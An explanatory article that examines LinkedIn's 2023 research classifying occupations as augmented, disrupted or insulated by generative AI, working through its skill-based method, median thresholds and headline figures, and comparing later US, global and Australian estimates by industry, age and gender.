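# LinkedIn's research on which occupations are exposed to generative AI

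## How LinkedIn classified occupations in August 2023

LinkedIn is a professional networking site, owned by Microsoft, where members list their jobs, education and skills. In August 2023 it published a classification of more than 600 occupations by how generative AI (GAI) might affect them. GAI is AI that produces text, images, code or other content, and the best-known example was ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had released the previous November. *Preparing the Workforce for Generative AI*, by Karin Kimbrough and Mar Carpanelli (2023), placed each occupation in one of three groups: augmented by GAI, disrupted by it, or insulated from it. Kimbrough was LinkedIn's chief economist and Carpanelli a data scientist, and both worked for its Economic Graph Research Institute, which publishes research from the company's data.

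LinkedIn calls those data the Economic Graph, which covers members, skills, jobs, companies and schools. Writing for the World Economic Forum (2016), the company described it as "a digital map of the global economy" that included more than 400 million workers. LinkedIn had over 950 million members by August 2023, and Kimbrough's (2025) slides, *How AI is Changing the Workforce*, list 1 billion members, 69 million companies and 41,000 skills. Members type in their own skills, and LinkedIn's taxonomists match the entries to a standard list. That list held about 38,000 skills in 249 groupings when Kimbrough and Carpanelli did their work, according to LinkedIn's *Future of Work Report* (2023).

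Most other researchers in this field start from tasks instead of skills. But according to the research brief *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), only a few countries, including the United States, Italy and Germany, keep detailed and regularly updated records of the tasks in each job. Using LinkedIn profiles avoids that problem, but LinkedIn acknowledges in its *Skills-First Report* that how members choose to use the site influences the data, and that habits differ between professions and regions. For example, a marketing manager has more reason than a roofer to keep a long list of skills up to date.

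### Exposure and its earlier measures

"Exposure" is the degree to which AI could perform the skills or tasks of an occupation. Economists usually use the term without implying that a job is in danger. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023) chose it in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* because it leaves open whether AI substitutes for workers or augments them. They rank telemarketing as the occupation most exposed to language models, and its score would be the same whether software suggested replies to a human telemarketer during a call or a bot made the call alone. However, a worker who reads that her occupation is "highly exposed" may reasonably conclude that her job is in danger, as the economist Michelle Yin remarks in *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), written for IZA World of Labor.

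LinkedIn built three earlier measures into its own, the oldest of which relies on patents. Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, measured the overlap between the text of patents and job task descriptions, so an occupation scores high when inventors have patented ways of doing what its workers do. Webb first tried the method on software and industrial robots and found that employment and wages had fallen in the occupations it marked as highly exposed to them, which is more of a historical check than most exposure measures have had. The scores only show how exposed occupations are relative to one another. Brookings' *What jobs are affected by AI?* applied Webb's method and normalised the results, and its scores do not give the percentage of an occupation's tasks that AI could do.

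The other two measures rely on human ratings. Felten, Raj and Seamans, in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* (2021), took ten applications of AI, such as image recognition, translation and real-time video games, and 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness. The abilities come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. A crowd-sourced survey supplied a rating of how closely each application relates to each ability. Adding up the ten ratings for ability j gives its exposure, A(j). The score of occupation k, which they call AI Occupational Exposure or AIOE, is a weighted average over the 52 abilities:

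AIOE(k) = Σ [A(j) × L(j,k) × I(j,k)] ÷ Σ [L(j,k) × I(j,k)]

Here L(j,k) is the prevalence of ability j in occupation k, and I(j,k) is its importance in that occupation. An imaginary occupation might have just two abilities, one with an exposure of 8 and a combined weight of 3, and the other with an exposure of 2 and a combined weight of 1. Its score would be (8 × 3 + 2 × 1) ÷ 4, or 6.5.

In March 2023 Felten and colleagues adapted the measure to ChatGPT by giving language modelling a weight of one and the other nine applications a weight of zero. Telemarketers and university teachers replaced genetic counsellors and financial examiners at the top of the list. Scores across all occupations hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.979 between the old and new versions.

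*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that Webb's ranking puts engineering and low-skill manual work near the top, whereas the scores of Felten and colleagues are higher for cognitive and analytical work. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, argues that the AIOE is largely a relabelled measure of how cognitive an occupation is, a fault Rai does not find in Webb's score. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues used both kinds of index, plus a third, to study firms that adopt AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2022), because each index rests on different assumptions about what AI can do.

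### From two prompts to 1,300 skills

LinkedIn's researchers began in February 2023 by giving ChatGPT 3.5 two prompts. In the first, they asked for the 100 top skills that AI technologies "can perform very well", and named ChatGPT, the image generator Dall-E and Google's language model LaMDA as examples. In the second, they asked for the 100 top skills that "can currently exclusively be performed by humans". They then used software to match the free text in both sets of answers to LinkedIn's taxonomy, and corrected the matches by hand.

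Two hundred answers cover little of a taxonomy of 38,000 skills, so the researchers expanded the lists using embeddings. An embedding represents a skill as a string of numbers, with related skills getting similar numbers. If "editing" is on a list, a skill such as "proofreading" should have a high similarity score to it. The researchers also looked at popular skill groups that contained the skills already found and reviewed the other skills in those groups by hand.

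In the last step, which they call "external validation", Kimbrough and Carpanelli matched the three academic scores to LinkedIn's taxonomy and trained a model to learn which skills contribute most to the three rankings. They then used the model to score every skill in the taxonomy. They do not report what kind of model it was, how well it fitted, or how many skills it added to or removed from the lists.

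This produced two lists, which together hold about 1,300 skills, or about 3% of the taxonomy. The first contains more than 500 GAI-replicable skills, those LinkedIn judged GAI most likely able to perform. The ones members add most often are writing, editing, translation, photography, financial reporting, data analysis and programming languages. The second contains more than 800 GAI-complementary skills. LinkedIn judged that only people could perform these at the time, and that they typically go together with GAI. They include leadership, negotiation, creativity, emotional intelligence, maintenance and repair, and military strategy.

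### Deciding which skills belong to an occupation

To apply the lists, LinkedIn needed to know which skills characterise each occupation. A simple count will not do, because it would put Microsoft Word near the top of almost everything. LinkedIn uses a ranking that it calls the skills genome, built with a standard formula from text analysis called TF-IDF, or term frequency–inverse document frequency. As the OECD, which publishes indicators from LinkedIn's data, explains in its method note *LinkedIn data*, the formula multiplies two quantities. One is how frequent a skill is within the occupation. The other is a logarithm that shrinks towards zero as the skill becomes common across all occupations. In symbols, for skill s and occupation o:

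score(s,o) = TF(s,o) × IDF(s), where IDF(s) = log(N ÷ n(s)) ÷ log N

N is the number of occupations, and n(s) is the number in which skill s appears. Dividing by log N is one way to get the range the OECD describes, from 0 for a skill found in every occupation to 1 for a skill found in only one.

For example, suppose Microsoft Word appears in 540 of 600 occupations, which gives it an IDF of about 0.016. A skill that appears in only six has an IDF of 0.72. If 30% of the members in an occupation list Word and 5% list the rare skill, Word scores 0.005 and the rare skill scores 0.036. The rare skill therefore ranks well above Word, even though six times as many members list Word.

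The genome therefore measures how distinctive a skill is, not how important it is. Leadership and teamwork are prominent on the complementary list, but people in all sorts of jobs claim them, so the formula tends to rank them lower. Neither appears among the complementary skills in LinkedIn's table of common occupations, which lists skills like classroom management for teachers and truck driving for drivers. The genome also doesn't measure hours, so it treats a lawyer who writes all day the same as one who writes for an hour a week if their profiles are alike. *Preparing Australia's Workforce for Generative AI* (2024), which LinkedIn Australia commissioned from the research firm Mandala, explicitly cautions that its analysis ignores how much time people spend using each skill.

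### Three groups from four cells

For each occupation, LinkedIn calculated the percentage of core skills on the replicable list and the percentage on the complementary list. It then normalised both figures and classified each occupation as high or low on each, using the medians as thresholds. This produced four combinations, which LinkedIn reduced to three groups by merging the two with a low replicable share.

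An augmented occupation has a high replicable share and a high complementary share. Kimbrough and Carpanelli give the example of a data analyst who uses GAI to compute and interpret metrics and spends the time saved on influencing colleagues. A disrupted occupation has a high replicable share and a low complementary share. Translators, for example, move from translating to checking machine translations. An insulated occupation has a low replicable share, whatever its complementary share. Estate agents might have GAI write the description of a house, but they still handle the relationships with clients themselves.

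The following six occupations are invented. The last two columns show what happens if AI improves so much that every replicable share doubles.

| Occupation | Replicable share | Complementary share | Group | Replicable share, doubled | Group after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32% | 34% | Augmented | 64% | Augmented |
| B | 30% | 8% | Disrupted | 60% | Disrupted |
| C | 26% | 20% | Disrupted | 52% | Disrupted |
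| D | 18% | 40% | Insulated | 36% | Insulated |
| E | 10% | 12% | Insulated | 20% | Insulated |
| F | 4% | 60% | Insulated | 8% | Insulated |
| *Median* | 22% | 27% | | 44% | |

Doubling every share also doubles the median, so each occupation stays on the same side of it. Occupation D ends up with a replicable share of 36%, higher than any occupation had at the start, and still counts as insulated. No change that preserves the order of the occupations affects the median split, which depends only on that order. By contrast, the number of occupations with at least a quarter of their skills on the replicable list rises from three to four, because that threshold is absolute. LinkedIn's most quoted figure, that 84% of its US members work in occupations above the quarter mark, also uses this absolute threshold and does not follow from the three groups.

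By definition, about half of all occupations lie above the median, so about half will be classed as either augmented or disrupted, whatever the year or technology. Only the division between those two groups is a finding, because it depends on how the two shares are correlated. If they were unrelated, a quarter of occupations would be augmented and a quarter disrupted. The insulated half is also mixed. D and F have many skills that LinkedIn reserves for people. E has few skills on either list, and if anything protects it, it is that its work falls outside what a chatbot does. Kimbrough and Carpanelli note that some insulated jobs are open to other kinds of automation, such as robotics.

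The share of people in the exposed groups can still be far from half, since occupations differ in size. If the six occupations have 1,000 members in total, with 500 in A, 200 in B, 100 each in C and D, and 50 each in E and F, then 80% of members work in exposed occupations. If the sizes of A and F were swapped, the figure would fall to 35%. This assumes that LinkedIn took the median across occupations, which is the natural reading of the paper. A median weighted by members would, by construction, put about half of all members in the exposed groups. In Australia, Mandala classified 23% of workers as augmented, 27% as disrupted and 50% as insulated, but that 50% does not measure how much of the country's work AI can do.

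### How much the skill lists can bear

LinkedIn asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chatbots can do. Another chatbot, or the same one on another day, might have answered differently, and later research gives this concern some support. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three leading language models rate identical tasks by the most widely used scoring rules. Average exposure differed 3.6-fold between models, and agreement fell as low as 57%. The comparison with LinkedIn is loose, since those models rated tasks one by one, while ChatGPT 3.5 only supplied 200 starting points, which people then corrected and extended. A model that rates everything three times higher would leave LinkedIn's groups unchanged, because they are split at the median, as the doubling showed. Disagreement about *which* tasks AI can do changes the order of occupations, however,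 and can move some into a different group. Kimbrough and Carpanelli don't report repeating the prompts or trying a second model, so there is no way to tell how many occupations would have changed groups.

The second prompt asked what only humans can do, and LinkedIn treated the answers as skills that complement GAI. But a skill that GAI can't perform doesn't necessarily complement it. A chatbot may be unable to do a plumber's repair work and also add nothing to its value. In economics, a skill complements AI if it becomes more valuable when AI does the rest of the work, and LinkedIn's procedure didn't test for that. The boundary between augmented and disrupted occupations therefore depends on the assumption that skills only humans have are complements to GAI. This is plausible for data analysts but much less so for "maintenance and repair", which is on the same list.

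LinkedIn used the three academic scores to train the model that scored the skills, so they can't serve as an independent check on its results. Any later agreement between LinkedIn's exposed occupations and those of Felten and colleagues is partly a result of that training. The scores did add evidence from patents and human ratings, which is useful for correcting a list made by ChatGPT. But two of the scores have a correlation of 0.979, so LinkedIn had closer to two sources than three, and that pair disagrees with the third score about engineers and manual workers. None of the three separates work that AI replaces from work that AI assists, so they couldn't help with the complementary list.

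The paper is also inconsistent about how many skills it counts for each occupation. In the main text, Kimbrough and Carpanelli write that they broke each occupation into its 100 core skills, but in the appendix the genome has 30. The difference could matter because a longer list includes more of the common skills that TF-IDF ranks lower. An occupation with 9 replicable skills in its top 30 (30%) might have only 20 in its top 100 (20%). The published figures don't settle which number is right. LinkedIn names two replicable skills for oil field operators, project commissioning and preventive maintenance planning, and gives their share as 1%, but two skills would be 7% of 30 or 2% of 100. Presumably LinkedIn weighted the skills in some way, or the table came from a different calculation.

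Kimbrough and Carpanelli anticipate part of this criticism. They state that the classifications are relative, because they normalised the data, and that they designed the framework to be "generalizable and dynamic", with results that should change as AI and occupations change. Both points are fair, and they make clear that "insulated" is not a promise. But numbers from 2023 tend to stay in use. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) describe how a rival set of scores from that year became central to the debate on the future of work, and Mandala adopted LinkedIn's definitions unchanged in 2024. LinkedIn later changed what it meant by "disruption".

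The two replies are also hard to reconcile. Kimbrough and Carpanelli suggest that changes over time in each industry's share of augmented and disrupted workers may indicate how fast GAI is spreading. But if LinkedIn updated the skill lists and recalculated the medians each time, about half of occupations would be exposed at every update, and the industry shares would change only because occupations had changed rank or workers had changed jobs. To measure a rise in exposure, LinkedIn would have to keep the August 2023 thresholds and count how many occupations had crossed them since.

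## What the August 2023 reports found for the United States

LinkedIn released its US results in the research paper and the *Future of Work Report*, which it wrote for professionals and business leaders. Both include the best-known result, Kimbrough and Carpanelli's estimate that 84% of US members work in occupations where GAI could affect at least a quarter of the core skills.

Because this threshold is absolute and the median split is relative, an occupation can count as insulated even if GAI could affect a quarter or more of its core skills. In technology, the most exposed industry, 77% of members work in augmented or disrupted occupations, so the share across all industries must be lower. But 84% of US members work in occupations that meet the threshold. At least 7% of US members therefore work in insulated occupations that meet it, and the real share is probably much higher.

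The wording of the 84% claim also varies. In the key findings at the front of the paper, Kimbrough and Carpanelli leave out "US" and write that the occupations could use GAI "to automate at least a quarter of routine tasks". The *Future of Work Report* includes "US" but uses the phrase "repetitive tasks". These wordings change the claim, because if routine tasks take up a fifth of someone's job, automating a quarter of them removes only 5% of the job. But "automate" is also stronger than "affect", which could mean help as well as replacement. LinkedIn's method doesn't separate routine tasks from other tasks, so it supports only the version about core skills.

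Leaving out "US" also expands the claim from about 170 million people to about 780 million. Kimbrough (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Karin Kimbrough*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that LinkedIn had over 200 million members in the United States and more than 930 million in total.

In September 2025 LinkedIn put the US figure at 85%, according to The Letter Two's *AI Forces a Skills Reset*. That one-point rise over two years seems very small given how much AI improved. One reason is that the measure had little room to rise, and it doesn't change when an occupation's replicable share goes from 30% to 90%. LinkedIn may also have kept much of its old skill list. Its 2025 examples of less affected jobs include oil field operators, estate agents and veterinarians, all of which it had described as relatively protected in 2023. The share of members in occupations with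 a replicable share above a half or three quarters would have been more informative.

### Fourteen occupations

The *Future of Work Report* has a table of 14 occupations that LinkedIn describes as some of the most common on its site. Together they cover nearly one in five US members. The last column below is 100% minus the two shares LinkedIn reports.

| Occupation | Replicable skills | People and specialised skills | Neither |
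|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Customer service representative | 76% | 4% | 20% |
| Salesperson | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| Cashier | 59% | 22% | 19% |
| Teacher | 45% | 53% | 2% |
| Event manager | 39% | 44% | 17% |
| Project manager | 28% | 44% | 28% |
| Childcare provider | 20% | 76% | 4% |
| Construction specialist | 11% | 78% | 11% |
| Driver | 9% | 88% | 3% |
| Medical doctor | 7% | 63% | 30% |
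| Nurse | 6% | 90% | 4% |
| Environmental health safety specialist | 3% | 70% | 27% |
| Oil field operator | 1% | 89% | 10% |

In the research paper, an occupation counts as augmented only if it has a high share of complementary skills as well as a high share of replicable ones. LinkedIn's table uses the term more loosely, labelling the replicable share for every job "potentially augmentable by GAI". Software engineers have the highest replicable share of the 14 occupations and the lowest share of people and specialised skills, so they appear disrupted by the paper's definition, as do customer service representatives. LinkedIn didn't publish the medians, so the classification of occupations in the middle of the table, such as cashiers, is uncertain.

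Under LinkedIn's definition, the 96% includes skills that GAI-assisted software could "partly" perform, and each skill counts in full whether the software can do nearly all of it or only a little. Fortune (2023) misread the figure as meaning that a robot can do most of what a software engineer can do.

LinkedIn suggests that engineers who write less code can focus on other parts of the job, such as Agile methodologies (organising software projects in short cycles), Microsoft Azure and Jira. LinkedIn counts skills of this kind as about 3% of the total, and it is hard to see how they would fill the time saved. Andrew Seaman, a LinkedIn news editor, was blunter, telling NBC San Diego that down the line "maybe one person can do the job of several" in occupations like software engineer, web designer and cashier.

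Kimbrough and Carpanelli don't expect any occupation to disappear in the near term because, they argue, none consists entirely of skills that generative AI can replicate. But an occupation can lose most of its workers without disappearing. They acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that employment also depends on whether demand grows when the work gets cheaper.

Some of the skills in the table are in the wrong category, or in both. Agile methodologies are a human skill for software engineers but a replicable one for project managers. The table also lists Azure, a cloud computing platform, and Jira, software for tracking work, as human skills, though neither is a people skill and it isn't obvious why only a person could handle them. For teachers, LinkedIn lists classroom management, special education and differentiated instruction (adapting lessons to individual pupils) as skills that humans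 need to perform, but on the next page it names the same three as areas where teachers might benefit from GAI's support. For nurses, it classes "patient care" as replicable but not "nursing". Mistakes like these could change whether an occupation is classed as augmented or disrupted.

### Restaurants, cashiers and the missing hours

Kimbrough and Carpanelli name five industries with the largest shares of US workers in exposed occupations. The insulated column is again the remainder.

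| Industry | Augmented | Disrupted | Insulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, information and media | 41% | 36% | 23% |
| Accommodation and food services | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| Wholesale | 26% | 46% | 28% |
| Financial services | 21% | 50% | 29% |
| Professional services | 31% | 38% | 31% |

The results for technology and finance are unsurprising, since much of the work there is writing, coding and analysing figures. But accommodation and food services has the highest augmented share of any industry and ties for second in total exposure, even though most people in hotels and restaurants cook, serve, clean or carry things, which a chatbot can't do. Kimbrough and Carpanelli don't comment on this result.

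The cashier row suggests how this could have happened. LinkedIn names food service planning and merchandising as replicable skills for cashiers, and stocking shelves, fast food and waiting tables among the human ones. None of these is taking payments, which is what a cashier does for most of a shift. Suppose a cashier's profile has ten distinctive skills, six of them replicable, and she spends 5% of her working time on those six. Her exposure would be 60% if measured by number of skills but 5% if measured by hours.

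Profiles leave out hours, and they also describe people more than jobs. A member has one list of skills for a whole career, so a cashier who used to wait tables may still list waiting tables. People also tend to choose skills that impress employers, and "merchandising" looks better than "scanning groceries". Axios raised a similar concern about LinkedIn's count of AI skills, since members report their own skills and may inflate them. According to *Skills First*, the web version of LinkedIn's 2023 *Skills-First Report*, the company links a skill to a job only if a very high number of people list the skill while holding that job. This guards against exaggeration by individuals, but it doesn't help when most people in an occupation describe themselves in the same flattering way.

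Differences in who joins LinkedIn may also explain part of the restaurant result. If hotel managers join more often than dishwashers do, the 54% figure could be about right for LinkedIn members but far too high for "US workers", the phrase Kimbrough and Carpanelli use.

The method can also understate exposure. Nurses keep records, and "documentation" is on LinkedIn's list of replicable skills, but it isn't among the skills LinkedIn names for nurses, and the skills genome would tend to rank such a common skill low. The 6% figure may therefore leave out paperwork that takes up a good part of a nurse's day.

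### Income, education, age and licences

Kimbrough and Carpanelli conclude that, unlike most earlier technologies, GAI has its most immediate impact on higher-paid and better-educated workers. Their examples of highly affected occupations are finance officer, mathematician and web designer. They compared US members in the quarter of jobs with the most replicable skills to members in the quarter with the fewest. Members in the top quarter were twice as likely to have at least a bachelor's degree, and they lived in communities where median incomes were 9% higher.

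The education result is stronger than the income result because it concerns the members themselves. The income figure comes from US Census data on where members live, so a cashier in a rich suburb would count as living in a high-income community. The 9% gap between communities is therefore weak evidence about pay. The table of occupations doesn't fit the claim very well either, since customer service representatives (76%) and cashiers (59%) are far more exposed than doctors (7%).

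Kimbrough and Carpanelli describe younger workers' exposure to GAI as "slightly higher", although their heading uses the stronger word "disproportionately". They explain that people starting their careers often do writing and analysis, and haven't yet developed skills such as leadership and negotiation. Members of Generation Z hold 57% of clinical research assistant jobs, which Kimbrough and Carpanelli class as open to disruption, and 49% of graphic design assistant jobs, which they class as open to augmentation. Baby boomers are more common in insulated jobs, and hold 33% of board memberships.

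LinkedIn gives everyone in an occupation the same classification, so a 25-year-old accountant and a 60-year-old accountant count as equally exposed. The differences between generations come entirely from the jobs they hold. If junior employees in an occupation do the work that AI can replicate while senior ones deal with clients, LinkedIn's figures understate the risk to younger workers.

Kimbrough and Carpanelli report that licensed and government-regulated jobs "may be 19% less exposed" than the average job. Jobs that rely on physical skills may be 10% less exposed, and jobs that need green skills, such as farming, may be 7% less exposed. If these are relative differences, they are modest. With an average replicable share of 40%, a licensed job would have a share of about 32% and a physical job 36%. The gap for physical work seems too small, perhaps because profiles of people in physical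 jobs contain office skills they seldom use, as the cashier row suggests.

The measure leaves out the protection that the law gives licensed jobs. Kimbrough and Carpanelli attribute the lower exposure of veterinarians and emergency dispatchers to moral judgment, critical thinking and human contact. But if only a licensed vet may sign a prescription, a vet is still needed even when software could have written it, and the skills listed on a profile don't include that legal requirement.

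### The projection that job skills will change by 65%

Both August documents also forecast how much the skills for LinkedIn members' jobs will change worldwide. Kimbrough and Carpanelli write that these skills had changed by 25% since 2015 and that, at this rate, the change would be "nearly 60%" by 2030. They add five percentage points for GAI, which brings the total to at least 65%.

If the 25% change had built up over the eight years to 2023, it would have grown by about 3.1 percentage points a year and, at that rate, would reach only 47% by 2030. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the 25% figure was already old. Kimbrough and Carpanelli attribute it to the *Skills-First Report*. In the web version of that report, LinkedIn repeats the figure and expects it to double by 2027, but gives no figure for 2030. More than a year earlier, LinkedIn's chief executive had written of a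 change of around 25% since 2015 that would double by 2027 (Roslansky, 2022, *Here's why the world of work urgently needs to put skills first*).

Those numbers fit a straight line if the 25% covers the six years from 2015 to 2021. The line reaches 50% in 2027 and 62.5% in 2030. In her testimony to Congress, Kimbrough gave a slightly lower global average of 24%. Over six years, that is four points a year, which gives 60% by 2030. This is a reconstruction, because Kimbrough and Carpanelli don't show their working, but it accounts for both the 2027 and the 2030 figures.

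At four points a year, however, the change should have reached about 32% by 2023. LinkedIn was still quoting 25%, so either it hadn't updated the number or change had slowed. If change had slowed, "nearly 60%" was too high. Kimbrough also testified that in most cases the pace had picked up during the COVID-19 pandemic, so those years may be a poor guide to the rest of the decade. Some of the change may have been in members' profiles rather than their work, since members added 380 million skills in the year before her testimony, over 40% more than in the previous year. The 25% is also an average. BusinessWorld's *AI adoption to lead to 65% job role change by 2030* gives LinkedIn's figures as 36% for Singapore and 27% for Australia.

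LinkedIn has revised the forecast at least twice. Microsoft's *AI at Work Is Here. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2024), produced jointly with LinkedIn, projects a change of 50% between 2016 and 2030, or 68% with GAI. The total rose by only three points, but the part expected without GAI fell by almost ten, while GAI's contribution rose from five points to 18. The method note describes the 50% as a linear extrapolation. For GAI, the researchers imagined a scenario in which easily replicated skills become less important than others, so the 18 points are based on an assumption about AI, not on observed change.

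By January 2025, LinkedIn's estimate was that 70% of the skills used in most jobs "will change" by 2030, according to its *Work Change Report*, as quoted in the World Economic Forum's *2025* (2025). NBC San Diego reports that LinkedIn calculated this from the skills listed in job descriptions and on profiles, using past shifts and projections about which skills AI can replicate. The rise from 65% to 70% therefore doesn't show a measured acceleration. Seaman, the LinkedIn editor, expected the skills to evolve rather than vanish altogether, which is a much weaker prediction than "70% will change" might suggest.

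### What LinkedIn sells

LinkedIn has a commercial interest in these numbers. The *Future of Work Report* goes straight from the 65% projection to promoting more than 300 AI courses on LinkedIn Learning, the company's training service. LinkedIn also states that GAI will affect about 59% of sellers' and marketers' skills, then announces new features for Sales Navigator and Campaign Manager, its products for those two groups. For recruiters, it describes its AI-assisted messages and job descriptions.

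Later reports continue the practice. Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn and sells the AI assistant Copilot, recommends LinkedIn Learning in its 2024 report as a place to build skills. LinkedIn's *Building a Future of Work That Works* (2026) tells employers that the company's AI hiring products can cut hiring time by 30%.

LinkedIn has a commercial interest in these findings. Large figures for skill change help to sell courses, and employers and members are more likely to welcome AI tools that "augment" people than tools that replace them. LinkedIn calls a job with 96% replicable skills "potentially augmentable", which fits that interest better than it fits the paper's own definitions. The interest doesn't make the estimates wrong, and a company that only wanted to sell AI tools would be unlikely to have classed half of US finance workers as open to disruption.

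## Estimates for the world, for countries and for women and men

In November 2023 LinkedIn published a second edition of its *Future of Work Report*, with averages for 49 countries instead of US results. It estimated that 55% of members worked in occupations exposed to generative AI. In *New AI Insights From LinkedIn*, the career coach Jeff Altman writes that 47% of members were in disrupted occupations and 8% in augmented ones, which leaves 45% in insulated ones. Altman applies these figures to all of LinkedIn's 1 billion members, but an average of 49 countries doesn't necessarily hold for members elsewhere.

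Mandala's Australian results from four months later use the August 2023 definitions. The augmented share in those results is almost three times as high, at 23%, and the disrupted share is only 27%.

### Why the augmented shares differ

The two sets of results also disagree about which industries and age groups GAI is most likely to augment.

| | 49 countries, November 2023 | Australia, March 2024 |
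|---|---|---|
| All augmented | 8% | 23% |
| All disrupted | 47% | 27% |
| All insulated | 45% | 50% |
| Augmented, technology and media | Under 7% | 36% |
| Augmented, retail | 14% | 17% |
| Augmented, Generation Z | 4% | 28% |

Mandala quotes the global 55% but doesn't explain why its own breakdown is so different. Real differences between countries are unlikely to explain it. In US figures that the World Economic Forum published in 2025, about 22% of members were in augmented occupations. The United States had roughly a fifth of LinkedIn's members, so if the 8% were an average weighted by members, the rest of the world would have to average about 4%. If each country counted equally, the countries other than the United States and Australia would have to average about 7%. Both averages are hard to believe because the two countries with separate figures are above 20%.

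The share of members in exposed occupations is much more consistent. Among Australian members, 57% of women and 52% of men were exposed, compared with 55% of women and 54% of men globally. The estimates therefore differ almost entirely in how they divide exposed occupations into augmented and disrupted, which depends on the complementary skills.

LinkedIn may have changed which skills it counts as complementary. The August 2023 list included technical skills, such as software innovation, but Altman's summary of the November results mentions only "people skills". If LinkedIn counted only people skills in November, many technical jobs would have moved from augmented to disrupted. That would explain why technology ranks below retail, where staff deal with customers all day. It would also explain why baby boomers have a higher augmented share than Generation Z in the November report, while in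 Australia they have a lower one (20% against 28%), because older workers have had longer to develop skills like leadership and negotiation.

This is an inference, and "people skills" may only have been a simpler name for the same list. A shorter list also wouldn't be enough by itself if LinkedIn recalculated the median, because half of all occupations would still have a high share of people skills. Nearly all the exposed occupations would have to be in the other half. Until there is a better explanation, the 8% and the 23% can't be taken as a difference between Australia and the rest of the world.

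### How Mandala arrived at 7.2 million workers

Mandala estimates that 7.2 million Australians, half the workforce, will need to adapt to GAI. LinkedIn's data only cover its members, so Mandala combined the data with employment figures from the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS). It matched LinkedIn's industries to the 19 that the ABS uses and multiplied the number of people employed in each by the shares of members who were augmented and disrupted. In professional services, for example, 28% of members were augmented and 42% disrupted. The industry employs 1,334,000 people, which gives about 374,000 augmented workers and 560,000 disrupted ones. Repeating the calculation for all 19 industries gives Mandala's totals of 3.3 million augmented and 3.9 million disrupted workers, allowing for rounding.

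This method corrects for industries that are over- or underrepresented on LinkedIn, but not for the mix of jobs within an industry. Mandala's figures imply that about 430,000 construction workers, or 32% of the industry, are exposed. That number is too high if site managers and estimators join LinkedIn more often than bricklayers do. The method also carries over the strange result for restaurants and hotels, where half of Australian workers count as augmented.

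The adjustment makes a noticeable difference. Mandala classifies 50% of all workers as insulated, but only 48% of men and 42% of women, which cannot average to 50%. The insulated shares for the three education levels, 40%, 44% and 38%, are even further from 50%. Presumably Mandala adjusted the national total for the size of each industry and left the breakdowns as simple shares of members. Exposure in Australia therefore ranges from 50% to about 60%, depending on which members LinkedIn counts and how it weights them.

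Something similar may explain an oddity in LinkedIn's November report. Overall, 47% of members work in disrupted occupations, but the shares by level of education run from 47% to 55%. The overall share could be that low only if almost all members were in the group with the lowest share. Members who leave their education off their profiles could account for the difference, if a smaller share of them work in disrupted occupations.

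### Comparing countries

Uneven membership is a bigger problem when comparing countries. For example, if half of a country's workers have office jobs, 70% of them exposed, and half have manual jobs, 20% of them exposed, its true exposure is 45%. If 80% of the office workers join LinkedIn but only 20% of the manual workers do, exposure among members will be 60%. A second country with an identical economy, where everyone joins, will appear 15 percentage points less exposed.

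The OECD limits its LinkedIn indicators to countries where the site covers at least 40% of the labour force. It makes an exception for India because of its economic importance, but warns that the Indian figures may give a less complete picture. A country could pass the 40% test even if very few of its farm workers or cleaners were on the site. The number of accounts is also a poor guide to how many workers use LinkedIn. The site has over 14 million members in Australia, where 14.3 million people have jobs, but some of those members will be students, retired people or people who have stopped using it.

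LinkedIn's August 2023 report also ranks countries by the AI Skills Index, which measures growth in AI skills among LinkedIn members, not how many jobs consist of work that AI could do. LinkedIn calculated it for 25 countries by dividing the share of members with at least two AI skills, such as machine learning or deep learning, by the share in January 2016. Singapore came first in June 2023 with an index of 20, meaning that the share had grown twentyfold, followed by Finland (16), Ireland (15), India (14) and Canada (13).

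A country that starts with almost no AI skills can grow very fast, so a high index doesn't mean that AI skills are common there. In the US, financial services had an index of 30 and technology only 11, but 2.2% of technology members had AI skills, compared with 0.9% in finance. The index also depends on which skills people choose to list. According to the World Economic Forum's *Gender Parity in the Intelligent Age* (2025), women were 29.8% of members who listed AI engineering skills, but 37.7% once LinkedIn included skills it inferred from the rest of their profiles.

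### Women and men

LinkedIn reports both the share of each occupation group who are women and the share of women who are in each of the three groups. For example, Kimbrough and Carpanelli reported in August 2023 that women made up 57% of US members in disrupted occupations. The table below gives the second measure, which shows how likely a woman is to be in each group. The insulated shares for the 49 countries and the United States are 100% minus the other two shares.

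| Members | Augmented | Disrupted | Insulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, 49 countries (2023) | 6% | 49% | 45% |
| Men, 49 countries (2023) | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Women, Australia (2024) | 21% | 36% | 42% |
| Men, Australia (2024) | 26% | 26% | 48% |
| Women, United States (2025) | 20.5% | 33.7% | 45.8% |
| Men, United States (2025) | 24.1% | 25.5% | 50.4% |

Meredith Somers's MIT Sloan article *LinkedIn's chief economist* also gives the global disrupted shares. The US figures are from the World Economic Forum's *How AI is worsening workplace gender gaps* (2025).

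In all three sets, women are more likely than men to be in disrupted occupations and less likely to be in augmented ones. The gap ranges from four percentage points globally to ten in Australia. Total exposure differs much less, by only one point globally.

The World Economic Forum confuses the two kinds of figure in its March 2025 paper. It gives "the share of women whose roles would be insulated" as 48%, but 48% is the share of insulated members who are women. The shares of women in disrupted, augmented and insulated jobs cannot add up to more than 100%, and 57%, 46% and 48% add up to 151%.

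The World Economic Forum's US figures from 2025 are probably LinkedIn's 2023 results in another form. If a population has equal numbers of women and men, the figures imply that women make up 57% of the disrupted group (33.7 ÷ (33.7 + 25.5)), 46% of the augmented group and 48% of the insulated group. LinkedIn produced exactly these percentages in 2023. The Forum's statement that these jobs "are being disrupted" isn't based on anything that happened to them between 2023 and 2025.

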